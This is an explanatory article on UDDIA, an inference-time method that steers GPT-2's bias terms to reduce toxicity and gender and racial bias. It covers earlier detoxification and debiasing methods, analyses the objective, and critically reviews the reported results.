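# UDDIA: reducing toxicity and social bias together while a language model writes

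## Toxicity, social bias and the earlier methods for reducing them

UDDIA (Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing based on Inference-time Adaptive optimization) is a method for making a language model's output less offensive and, at the same time, more even-handed between demographic groups. Yang, Yi and colleagues, working mainly at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, introduced it in October 2022 in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023. They tested it on GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that current systems far outperform.

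### Steering a model while it writes

A model like GPT-2 writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program usually discards the least likely tokens. It then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

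One way to make a language model's output less toxic or biased is to train the model further on better text, which requires data and computing time. The alternative is to skip this training and intervene while the model writes, by shifting the scores, altering the intermediate results, or putting something in front of the prompt. UDDIA intervenes during writing by taking gradient steps on the model's bias terms, which are constants inside each layer of the network and have nothing to do with social bias. Attribute classifiers, small models that estimate whether a token or text is toxic or has to do with a particular group, guide these steps. UDDIA-b only debiases, UDDIA-t only detoxifies, and UDDIA-u does both.

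### Two different kinds of fault

Toxicity is a property of a single text. Nearly all the work in this area measures it with Perspective API, a Google service that scores texts from 0 to 1 for being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. By convention, a text counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. The score is the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text at 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one at 0.6 but is not necessarily nastier. The API is useful but imperfect. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), three of the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts by hand and agreed with it 80% of the time.

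Social bias is a difference between distributions. Write a = 0 for one group and a = 1 for another, and let p(x | a) be the probability that the model produces text x when the prompt concerns that group. Yang and colleagues define the bias as the total variation distance between the two:

D = ½ Σₓ | p(x | a = 0) − p(x | a = 1) |

The UDDIA paper illustrates bias without toxicity using two prompts, "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". Suppose the model continues the first with a remark about the man being energetic all day and the second with one about the woman's depressed mood. Neither sentence contains an offensive word, and a toxicity classifier would pass both, but the model is biased if it keeps doing this over many samples. For the opposite case, the paper gives a passage in which one woman crudely tells a friend that she has no courage, money or friends. It classes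 the passage as toxic and unbiased because the insult does not attack anyone as a member of a group. By the paper's own definition, a single passage cannot rule out bias, so the "unbiased" label is correct only if the model would write such insults about men just as readily.

A paired-prompt test, or counterfactual evaluation, checks for bias by comparing the continuations of two prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, so any systematic difference comes from that mention. An ordinary prompt such as "I like to eat" rarely leads a model to write about gender, so researchers mention the group in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used a simple set, with ten templates for each group (20 prompts for gender, 30 for race), and a diverse set built from more varied sentences (1,000 for gender, 1,500 for race).

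### The measurements

Local bias is a difference in the model's token probabilities. For example, "doctor" may be more likely after "The man was known as" than after "The woman was known as". Local bias is usually measured with the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Global bias is a difference in some property of whole continuations, such as their average sentiment or toxicity.

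Another such property is regard, a classifier's rating of how favourably a text portrays the group it mentions. Emily Sheng and colleagues introduced it in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) because sentiment can be a misleading measure of this. For example, a sentence about a man famous for his kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but portrays him favourably.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Researchers usually score a smaller model's output with a larger model and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. UDDIA also checks the perplexity of each finished text. If it exceeds a threshold, TH, a rule called redo generates the whole text again with fewer layers tuned.

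RealToxicityPrompts is the standard test bed for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half to get a prompt and its original continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. The model being tested continues each prompt, usually 25 times and for up to 20 tokens. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Both metrics depend on the most toxic continuation of each prompt, so they rise as more continuations are sampled. Small GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

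### Earlier methods against toxicity

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) is the option that retrains the model. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a second phase of training on text from the field where the model will be used, such as biomedicine. Gehman and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity by continuing GPT-2's training on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. The toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23.

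*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, stores intermediate results for the tokens already written and computes each new token from this cache. Before each token, PPLM takes three to ten gradient steps that change the cache in the direction a classifier associates with the wanted attribute, with a penalty for straying from the unmodified model's predictions. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.17 with PPLM. However, they drew only ten continuations per prompt because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, and this gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

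*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoided most of that computation by training a smaller language model to write in two modes, toxic and non-toxic. For each possible next token, Bayes' rule converts the small model's probabilities under the two modes into the probability that the text including that token is non-toxic. GeDi raises this probability to a power ω, which sets the strength of the steering, and multiplies the main model's probability for the token by the result. Two passes through the small model score every token in the vocabulary, so GeDi ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM on the largest GPT-2.

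DExperts, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, works on the scores directly. It needs an "expert", a model trained further on non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. With z for the main model's scores and z⁺ and z⁻ for those of the expert and anti-expert, the next token comes from

softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α sets the strength; the main experiments used α = 2. Equivalently, DExperts multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability, raised to the power α, and then rescales. A token that both helpers find equally likely keeps its standing, and one that the anti-expert favours loses ground. Only tokens that the main model already considers plausible are eligible, which keeps the helpers from dragging in nonsense.

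### Earlier methods against social bias

An adversarial trigger is a string of tokens placed before the prompt. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, start from "the the the the the the" and swap tokens one at a time. They keep a swap if it makes sentences with neutral or positive regard more probable, and sentences with negative regard less probable, for both groups in a pair. The finished trigger is usually gibberish, but on small GPT-2 it narrowed the gap in negative regard for every pair they tried (man and woman, Black and White, gay and straight).

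*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) describes Self-Debiasing, a method that needs no search or training data. It runs the model a second time with a preface that describes the text as discriminating against people because of, for example, their gender. If the preface makes a word more likely, the method multiplies that word's ordinary probability by a factor between 0 and 1, and other words keep their weight. The method relies on the model associating the preface, at least roughly, with the kind of text it describes. In the related task of recognising such content in finished text, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

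A-INLP, short for autoregressive iterative nullspace projection, removes information instead. Paul Pu Liang and colleagues described it in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021). A linear classifier first learns to predict gender, say, from the model's internal representation of the text so far. A projection then deletes the directions that the classifier relied on, and the model computes a second set of token probabilities, p̂, from what is left. *FairPy* (2023), a toolkit that includes the method, gives the final distribution as a mixture with the original one, p*:

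p = α p̂ + (1 − α) p*

The parameter α controls how much of the projection applies, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. A-INLP can choose a new α at each step based on the likely next tokens that are prone to bias.

### Side effects of detoxification

None of the four toxicity methods takes into account its effects on different groups. Two papers from 2021 suggested that this was a mistake.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a simple output filter to the medium-sized GPT-2. They then measured each detoxified model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets written by people, where higher perplexity means that the model predicts the text less well. Some tweets were in African-American English, some were White-Aligned English equivalents of those tweets, and others mentioned minority identities with words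 such as "gay" or "Muslim". The filter acts only on finished text, so it does not change perplexity.

| Perplexity on non-toxic tweets (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-Aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| African-American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Minority identity mentions | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

PPLM clearly did more damage on text with identity mentions, where it multiplied perplexity by 4.3, than on White-Aligned English, where it multiplied it by 2.1. The evidence that it disproportionately harmed African-American English is weaker than the large perplexities suggest. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and PPLM raised both by almost the same factor (2.2 and 2.1). The gap grew much wider when Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi.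 The ratio between the two dialects' perplexities rose from 3.1 without detoxification to 384.5 at the strongest setting they report. Some of the overall rise in perplexity also comes from training the methods on website comments and testing them on tweets.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the models' writing, using 50 prompts in each dialect and three judges per comparison. Every method produced less toxicity than GPT-2, but the continuations were lower in quality for prompts in African-American English. Detoxified models tended to change the subject. Judges preferred GeDi to GPT-2 for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with White-Aligned ones. They trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who do not know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and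 the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern at DeepMind with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They tested PPLM, output filtering, and training from scratch on data with toxic documents removed. The strictest training-data filter kept 22% of the documents and cut toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.17. It also made the model worse at predicting text in general, especially some kinds of text. The unfiltered model had almost equal loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American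 English than on those in White-Aligned English.

These loss figures come from filtered training data, so they are only indirect evidence about steering methods. The gaps between groups were small for the output filter, but Welbl and colleagues proved that even a heavily biased filter can produce small gaps. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of samples, it can raise the loss on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. Even if a filter rejected nine samples in ten, and every rejected sample was about women, it could add no more than 0.023 per token to the loss on a 100-token document.

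They also found that the toxicity score became unreliable after strong detoxification. Human raters judged most texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The score's unreliability also casts doubt on comparisons between groups. With the same model, prompts in African-American English had a toxicity probability of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for White-Aligned English, but human raters saw no such difference in 100 samples per dialect.

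Yang and colleagues cite both papers as reasons to handle toxicity and social bias in one objective. Those papers mostly measured how well a detoxified model predicts or continues language by and about a group, not the gaps in regard or sentiment that debiasing methods try to close.

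## How UDDIA adjusts the model at each token

For each new token, GPT-2 makes its ordinary prediction. Attribute classifiers then estimate how closely the likely tokens are associated with a gender, a race or toxicity. If UDDIA's rules require a correction, UDDIA takes a gradient step that changes some of the model's bias terms, and GPT-2 predicts the token again. The program adds the token from this second prediction to the text.

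### The objective

UDDIA tries to reduce the mutual information between the next token x and an attribute a, such as gender. Mutual information measures how much the token reveals about the attribute, and it is zero if the two are independent. Write q(x) for the model's probability for token x, p(a | x) for a classifier's estimate of the attribute given the token, and p(a) for a prior that the user chooses. Yang and colleagues start from this token loss:

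L(token) = Σₓ q(x) Σₐ p(a | x) log [ p(a | x) / p(a) ]

Their Lemma 1 gives a second form of the same objective. For two groups with prior weights α and 1 − α, it is

α KL( p(x | a = 0) ‖ q(x) ) + (1 − α) KL( p(x | a = 1) ‖ q(x) )

Here p(x | a = 0) is the token distribution for the first group. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the second distribution matches the first and is zero only when they are identical. If the two group distributions stay fixed, the best q is their mixture, α p(x | a = 0) + (1 − α) p(x | a = 1). For gender, UDDIA gives each group a weight of one half. For toxicity, it lets the weight of "toxic" approach zero, so the mixture approaches the non-toxic distribution.

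Suppose, for example, that the prompt is "The woman worked as a" and the only possible next words are nurse, doctor and teacher. The female-linked distribution over these words is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and the male-linked one is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Averaging them gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which makes nurse and doctor equally likely. If GPT-2 predicts (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), moving to this average lowers the second form of the loss from 0.232 to 0.146.

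The first form, by contrast, is a weighted sum of the model's token probabilities once the classifier and the prior are fixed. Each token's weight depends on how far the classifier's estimate for it departs from the prior. In the example, nurse and doctor both have a weight of 0.243 and teacher has a weight of zero. The loss is therefore 0.146 for both GPT-2's skewed prediction and the balanced mixture, and it would be lowest if the model always wrote "teacher". Gradient descent on the three scores would still narrow the gap between nurse and doctor, because the more probable word's score falls faster, but it would also make both words less likely. The mixture therefore correctly describes only the second form with fixed group distributions. Yang and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical guarantee, which is too strong for a procedure that computes the first form.

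The token loss also ignores the text so far. To take it into account, UDDIA adds a context loss, in which c stands for the prompt and everything written after it:

L(context) = Σₓ q(x | c) KL( p(a | x, c) ‖ p(a | x) )

For each token, UDDIA compares the classifier's estimate for the whole text, including that token, with its estimate for the token alone. The two losses together approximate the mutual information between the token and the attribute, given the context. The derivation leaves out a term for the link between the attribute and the context.

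If one toxic token decides how the classifier rates the whole text, it adds little to the context loss, because the two estimates agree and the divergence between them is small. The formula therefore does not support Yang and colleagues' interpretation that the loss takes more probability from a token much more toxic than the text before it. The term still helped in a test on simple gender prompts. Removing it raised the combined difference in regard, sentiment and toxicity between the two groups from 2.13 to 3.06, and raised perplexity slightly.

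### The classifiers

No ready-made classifier existed for the group a single token is associated with, so Yang and colleagues built one from GPT-2's word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. They start with seed words for each group, such as "she", "her", "woman" and "girl". Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the seed words' embeddings vary most, and this direction, vₐ, represents the group. The classifier takes the cosine similarity between vₐ and a token's embedding e(x), and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

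p(a | x) = exp( cos(vₐ, e(x)) / β ) / Σ exp( cos(vₐ′, e(x)) / β )

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups. The parameter β sets how sharply the classifier separates them, and is 0.1 for gender and 0.05 for race. For example, if a word's similarity to the female direction is 0.1 higher than its similarity to the male one, β = 0.1 gives probabilities of 73% for female and 27% for male. For the context loss, the classifier uses the average embedding of all tokens in the text.

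This classifier needs little computation because the program can calculate p(a | x) for the whole vocabulary in advance. It is also crude, because it gives a token the same association in every sentence and because race has no neat word pairs like "she" and "he". The seed words for race are mostly first names, surnames and place names, such as "Lakisha", "Ellen", "Choi" and "Portugal", and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these give a weaker signal.

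For toxicity, UDDIA uses the classifier from PPLM, an earlier method that takes gradient steps on the model's cache. The classifier's input is the average of GPT-2's output representations, so its score for a token depends on the context. UDDIA takes only one gradient step per token and drops PPLM's penalty for diverging from the unmodified model.

PPLM's classifier loss differs from the mutual information in UDDIA's objective. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues try to show that a step that reduces PPLM's loss also reduces the context loss under two conditions. First, the classifier must give toxicity a probability of at least some p₀, both for the token alone and for the token in context. Second, the gradient for fluency must oppose the gradient for toxicity strongly enough.

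The proof does not work as written. It requires the logarithm of the ratio between the two toxicity probabilities to be at least −2 log p₀, but the first condition limits this logarithm to −log p₀. With p₀ = 0.5, the logarithm would have to be at least 1.39 but can be at most 0.69. The sign is also wrong, because the appendix defines PPLM's loss as −log p(toxic), and minimising that would make the text more toxic. In PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues detoxify by following the negative gradient of the toxicity model, which is the opposite direction. This sign error is probably only in the appendix, since UDDIA-t did lower toxicity in the experiments.

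### When UDDIA intervenes

When debiasing, UDDIA leaves most of the work to a test that it applies at every token. It measures how far the model's prediction is from each group's token distribution, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σₓ (√p(x) − √q(x))² )

UDDIA intervenes when the prediction is much closer to one group's distribution than to the other's, with a threshold of 0.12 for gender and 0.015 for race on the gap between the two distances. It estimates each group's distribution by multiplying a token's overall frequency in a text collection by p(a | x) and dividing by p(a). These distributions don't depend on the prompt, so a prediction may be far from both, and UDDIA uses only the gap to decide whether to intervene.

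In the invented example, GPT-2's prediction is very close to the female-linked distribution, and the gap is more than twice the threshold:

| Prediction | Nurse | Doctor | Teacher | Distance to female-linked | Distance to male-linked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.056 | 0.338 | 0.28 |
| After correction | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.172 | 0.226 | 0.05 |
| Equal mixture | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

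UDDIA would intervene on the first prediction and stop by the time it reached the second. It could stop before reaching the equal mixture. If nurse had a probability of 0.36 and doctor 0.24, the gap would already be below 0.12, so UDDIA would accept a prediction in which nurse is 1.5 times as likely as doctor.

UDDIA applies the test to one prompt at a time and never compares "The woman worked as a" with "The man worked as a", although social bias is a difference between the two. If the model gave both prompts the same skewed prediction, there would be no bias between them, but UDDIA would still intervene on both. The approach works to the extent that moving every prediction towards the middle also moves the predictions for different groups closer together. It can overcorrect, because some words should depend on the gender in the prompt. In one sample in the paper, UDDIA-b continues "The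 man was described as" with a passage about a "pregnant woman with a child".

The main text describes a correction in which UDDIA keeps optimising until the gap falls below the threshold, but a comment in the pseudo-code states that one step is enough.

For toxicity, UDDIA-t intervenes at every token without first testing whether it needs to. Yang and colleagues also tried intervening only when the classifier's toxicity probability exceeded 0.005, using 1,000 prompts, five continuations of each, and no redo. Compared with this selective rule, intervening at every token lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 14.3% to 4.0% but raised perplexity from 37.6 to 47.1. They suggest that the selective rule is less effective against toxicity because toxic content can span many tokens and the classifier is too imperfect for a threshold on its output to be reliable.

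### Which parameters change

Much of the computation in a GPT-2 layer has the form Wh + b, where h is the incoming vector, W is a large matrix of weights and b is the bias term. UDDIA changes only b, which affects about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

The idea came from ordinary training, where *BitFit* (2021) showed that training only the bias terms, plus a small output classifier for the task, could match training all of a model's parameters on language-understanding tasks. The result was for BERT-type models, which are small by later standards. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few parameters, later work found that BitFit does significantly worse than full training in models with more than a billion parameters.

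When debiasing, UDDIA tunes the bias terms in all the layers, which is practical because the embedding classifier takes so little computation. On the 12-layer version of GPT-2, tuning more layers reduced bias further. The combined difference in regard, sentiment and toxicity was 3.74 for the unmodified model, 3.30 with the top three layers tuned, 2.54 with six and 2.13 with all twelve. Detoxifying requires a gradient from the toxicity classifier at every token, and the computation grows with the number of layers the gradient passes through, so UDDIA-t tunes only the upper layers.

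UDDIA-b and UDDIA-t also differ in how long their changes last. UDDIA-b restores the original bias terms only before each new prompt, so a correction made at one token affects the rest of the text. UDDIA-t restores them before every token. It also uses a learning rate of 0.06, twenty times the 0.003 that UDDIA-b uses for gender.

Changing b to b + Δb adds the same vector, Δb, to the result of that computation, whatever the input. UDDIA therefore closely resembles the use of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations (its intermediate results) to change its behaviour. The resemblance is closest for bias terms at the end of a layer's computation. Other bias terms act less directly. For example, changing the bias term that helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to can have a different effect in each sentence.

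UDDIA differs from other steering methods mainly in when it computes the vector. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes a typical approach to social bias, which computes the vector before generation begins. This approach runs the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other and takes the first principal component of the differences. *SALSA* (2026), which steers speech recognition models, uses gradient steps as UDDIA does, but in a training phase of up to 20 passes through the data, with the model itself frozen. It also rescales each steered activation to its original length, a safeguard that UDDIA lacks.

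A vector prepared before generation can be applied more strongly to some texts than to others. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) sets the strength by how far the input's activation already points in the biased direction, and its standard setting subtracts exactly that component. *LiSeCo* (2024) places a small trained classifier at each layer and corrects the activation only where the classifier rates it as toxic. Both adapt to the text, as UDDIA does, but neither has to compute gradients while the model writes. UDDIA computes them at every correction, which lets it use any objective that has a gradient without preparing a vector in advance.

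UDDIA also requires a model with bias terms. GPT-2 has them throughout, but *Scaling Down to Scale Up* notes that Google's T5 has very few and Meta's LLaMA has none. UDDIA in its original form would have nothing to tune in LLaMA, but a program can easily insert an extra vector that starts at zero. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) does this in Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, adding one learned vector to the output of each layer, although it learns the vectors in training rather than while the model writes.

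### Redo

Redo decides how many of the upper layers to tune. The detoxification experiments used GPT2-Large, which has 36 layers, and redo goes through these steps:

1. Generate the whole continuation with the bias terms in the top 18 layers tuned.
2. Measure the continuation's perplexity with the original, untuned GPT2-Large.
3. If the perplexity is below the threshold, TH, keep the text and stop.
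4. Otherwise, start again from the prompt with three fewer layers tuned: 15, then 12, 9, 6 and finally 3.
5. If all six attempts fail, keep the one with the lowest perplexity.

Yang and colleagues reason that tuning fewer layers disturbs the model less, so the text should become more fluent. They keep tuning the upper layers because earlier research found that these learn more specific features. Each attempt also draws new random tokens, so a later attempt may pass because of luck as well as lighter tuning.

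Welbl and colleagues used a similar loop in their output filter, but it tested for toxicity. The filter drew samples until one had a toxicity score below 0.01, and if none did, it returned the least toxic. Redo tests perplexity and never checks toxicity. If a text fails the test, Redo replaces it with one written with weaker detoxification. If every attempt fails, it returns the most fluent text, even if that text is the most toxic of the six.

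### Combining the two aims

UDDIA-u adds the debiasing loss, weighted by 0.05 for gender or 0.06 for race, to the toxicity loss and takes one gradient step on the total. Yang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of when the debiasing loss applies. In their main account and pseudo-code, it applies only at tokens where the Hellinger gap exceeds the threshold. In Appendix C.2, they write that UDDIA-u follows the detoxifying scheme for both when to intervene and what to tune, which would apply the debiasing loss at every token.

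They justify adding the losses with Theorem 1. If the attributes are independent of each other, the theorem states, the mutual information between a token and all of them together equals the sum of the separate values. In fact this needs a further assumption, that the attributes are also independent once the token is known. For two independent attributes, the correct equation is

I(x; a₁, a₂) = I(x; a₁) + I(x; a₂) + I(a₁; a₂ | x)

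and the theorem omits the last term.

In an extreme case, the separate losses can completely miss a word's connection to toxicity and gender. Suppose that half of all texts are about women and half about men, and that half of each are toxic. A certain word appears only in toxic texts about women and non-toxic texts about men, equally often in each. The word alone gives no information about gender, because half of its uses concern women, or about toxicity, because half of its uses are toxic. Both separate losses are zero, so neither pushes UDDIA-u to change the word's probability. However, anyone who knows the subject's gender can tell from the word whether the text is toxic. The mutual information between the word and the two attributes together is one bit, the most possible in this case. This is the "exclusive or" of logic, a standard example of two facts that are informative only in combination.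 Real words are rarely so balanced, but abuse aimed at one group is a combination of toxicity and group, and the sum of separate losses can miss part of it.

Yang and colleagues recognise that attributes such as race and toxicity are not independent in real text, and they derive an additional loss to handle two dependent attributes. This loss compares p(a₁ | a₂, x) with p(a₁ | x), which is another form of the omitted term, and it would detect the word in the example. Computing it would require another classifier that estimates one attribute from the token and the other attribute. They did not build this classifier, writing that "the current setting is satisfactory", and left it to future work.

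## What the tests of toxicity and social bias found

Yang and colleagues tested UDDIA-b on the 12-layer GPT-2, and UDDIA-t and UDDIA-u on the 36-layer GPT2-Large. UDDIA-t and UDDIA-u reduced toxicity sharply in every test. The results on social bias were weaker and varied with the prompts, the groups and the measure.

### Gender bias

Each model wrote texts of up to 30 tokens, 100 for each of the 20 simple gender prompts and ten for each of the 1,000 diverse ones. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between the two genders in sentiment, toxicity and regard. They combined the three gaps with a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of their squares), which gives extra weight to the largest.

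Averaged over both sets of prompts, UDDIA-b lowered the combined gap from 2.77 to 1.64. The best of the earlier methods, Self-Debiasing, reached 2.21. The lead comes from the simple prompts, as a separate calculation for each set shows:

| Combined gender gap (computed from the reported gaps) | GPT-2 | Trigger | Self-Debiasing | A-INLP | UDDIA-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 3.74 | 3.28 | 3.09 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
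| Diverse prompts | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

On the diverse prompts, which are closer to real text, all four methods did about equally well. UDDIA-b narrowed the regard gap there from 1.91 to 1.01 and the sentiment gap from 2.79 to 2.10, but it widened the toxicity gap from 0.42 to 1.16. That increase is more than three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably not due to chance. Yang and colleagues blame the simple word-embedding classifier, which they chose for speed.

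The result on simple prompts also depends on the length of the texts. UDDIA-b beat GPT-2 at all four lengths they tried, but the margin was by far the smallest at 20 and 40 tokens:

| Combined gender gap, simple prompts | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.25 | 3.74 | 2.48 | 3.16 |
| UDDIA-b | 2.98 | 2.13 | 2.21 | 1.97 |

The main experiments used 30 tokens, where the margin was largest. GPT-2's own score goes up and down with no clear trend, which suggests that 20 prompts give a noisy measurement.

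UDDIA-b did best on local bias, the difference in token probabilities between paired prompts. It lowered the Hellinger distance (multiplied by 100) from 15.24 to 10.89, while all three earlier methods raised it. UDDIA-b also uses a Hellinger distance to decide when to intervene, so this measure is close to what it controls directly.

Removing the context loss undid more than half of UDDIA-b's improvement over GPT-2 in the combined gap on simple prompts. All three component gaps widened: regard from 3.54 to 4.93, sentiment from 0.79 to 1.36 and toxicity from 0.63 to 1.42. In a separate test, tuning only two kinds of bias term in each layer narrowed UDDIA-b's regard gap to 2.50 but widened its sentiment gap to 4.37, above GPT-2's 2.89.

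Human raters also found less bias in texts from UDDIA-b than in texts from GPT-2 or A-INLP. Three college students took a two-hour course on biased language, passed a quiz and then rated 200 texts from each model without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average bias was 3.60 for GPT-2, 3.04 for A-INLP and 2.88 for UDDIA-b.

Yang and colleagues label the bottom of this scale "most unbiased" beside the results but "most anti-stereotypical" in the raters' instructions. If the raters followed their instructions, a neutral text would presumably score 3, and A-INLP came slightly closer to that than UDDIA-b. The difference in wording matters because UDDIA-b sometimes reverses a stereotype, as in one sample where it continues "The man worked as" with "a waitress at a bar".

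### Racial bias

GPT-2's gaps between African, European and Asian people were several times larger than its gender gaps, and here an earlier method clearly beat UDDIA-b. Adversarial triggers, the gibberish strings placed before a prompt, did better on regard and sentiment with both sets of prompts:

| Gap between racial groups | GPT-2 | Trigger | UDDIA-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard, simple prompts | 15.39 | 7.24 | 12.07 |
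| Sentiment, simple prompts | 10.24 | 4.54 | 6.39 |
| Toxicity, simple prompts | 13.67 | 4.31 | 2.70 |
| Regard, diverse prompts | 10.90 | 5.40 | 8.81 |
| Sentiment, diverse prompts | 5.70 | 2.20 | 4.82 |
| Toxicity, diverse prompts | 9.90 | 2.85 | 6.52 |

With the gaps combined as before, the trigger cut GPT-2's racial bias by almost 60% on both sets of prompts. UDDIA-b cut it by 39% on the simple prompts and 24% on the diverse ones, close to its reductions for gender. Its weak seed words for race, mostly names and places, therefore probably don't fully explain why it did worse than the trigger.

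### Toxicity

To test detoxification, Yang and colleagues used the 10,000 non-toxic prompts on which Liu and colleagues had tested DExperts, with 25 continuations of each. Plain GPT2-Large had a toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, of 52.0%. UDDIA-t lowered this to 17.2% with a perplexity threshold of 40 and to 18.9% with the stricter threshold of 30. Both results were better than those of GeDi (21.7%) and DAPT (36.0%) but worse than that of DExperts (12.8%). UDDIA-u, which adds the debiasing loss, lowered it to 6.5%.

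Three raters also judged the toxicity of 200 texts from each of GPT-2, DExperts and UDDIA-t, on a scale from 1 (least toxic) to 5. The averages were 1.66, 1.25 and 1.20. These scores are low because the raters saw randomly chosen texts, whereas toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25. The ratings support the claim that UDDIA-t reduces toxicity, but they are weak evidence that it does so better than DExperts. There are no such ratings for UDDIA-u, so Perspective API is the only evidence for its 6.5%.

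The debiasing loss lowers toxicity by almost two thirds, which is surprising because the loss has a small weight and most prompts do not mention gender. In a subset of 1,000 prompts, only 175 contained a gender word from the researchers' list. Yang and colleagues present the result as evidence for handling both problems together, but they do not test why it happens.

One plausible reason is that toxic language is often gendered. UDDIA's loss favours words with no link to either gender, such as "teacher" in the earlier example. Several of the toxic GPT-2 continuations in the paper are sexual, so steering away from gendered words would also remove some of that language. In the test on gendered prompts described below, UDDIA-b cut toxicity probability from 71.4% to 40.0% without using a toxicity classifier.

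The extra loss may also make the intervention stronger. Testing UDDIA-t with larger steps, or with an added loss unrelated to gender, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper includes neither test. Redo probably explains little, because in a smaller test of UDDIA-t, toxicity probability was 4.3% with redo and 4.0% without it.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, which is exactly 1,580.20 for both UDDIA-t and UDDIA-u. A loss that changes the model's predictions enough to remove most of the remaining toxicity should change the perplexity at least slightly. Either the debiasing loss had no effect in that test or one of the figures is a mistake.

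### Toxicity and gender bias together

The main test of UDDIA-u used the 175 prompts with a gender word. Yang and colleagues paired each with a copy in which they swapped the word for its counterpart, such as "woman" for "man". They then combined the gaps in perplexity, regard and toxicity into one score, again with a quadratic mean:

| Method | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity gap | Regard gap | Toxicity gap | Combined gap |
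|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 71.4 | 5.50 | 0.81 | 20.6 | 12.32 |
| DAPT | 52.6 | 6.35 | 0.77 | 25.1 | 14.95 |
| PPLM | 70.9 | 10.46 | 0.73 | 27.4 | 16.94 |
| DExperts | 19.7 | 6.26 | 0.87 | 20.0 | 12.11 |
| UDDIA-b | 40.0 | 3.41 | 0.56 | 30.9 | 17.95 |
| UDDIA-t | 28.3 | 2.84 | 1.14 | 24.6 | 14.31 |
| UDDIA-u | 10.0 | 3.10 | 0.24 | 15.4 | 9.07 |

UDDIA-u has both the lowest toxicity and the lowest combined gap, but the combined gap almost entirely measures toxicity. For GPT2-Large, the toxicity gap accounts for 93% of the sum of squares and the regard gap for about 0.1%. If the regard gap were zero, the combined gap would fall only from 12.32 to 12.31.

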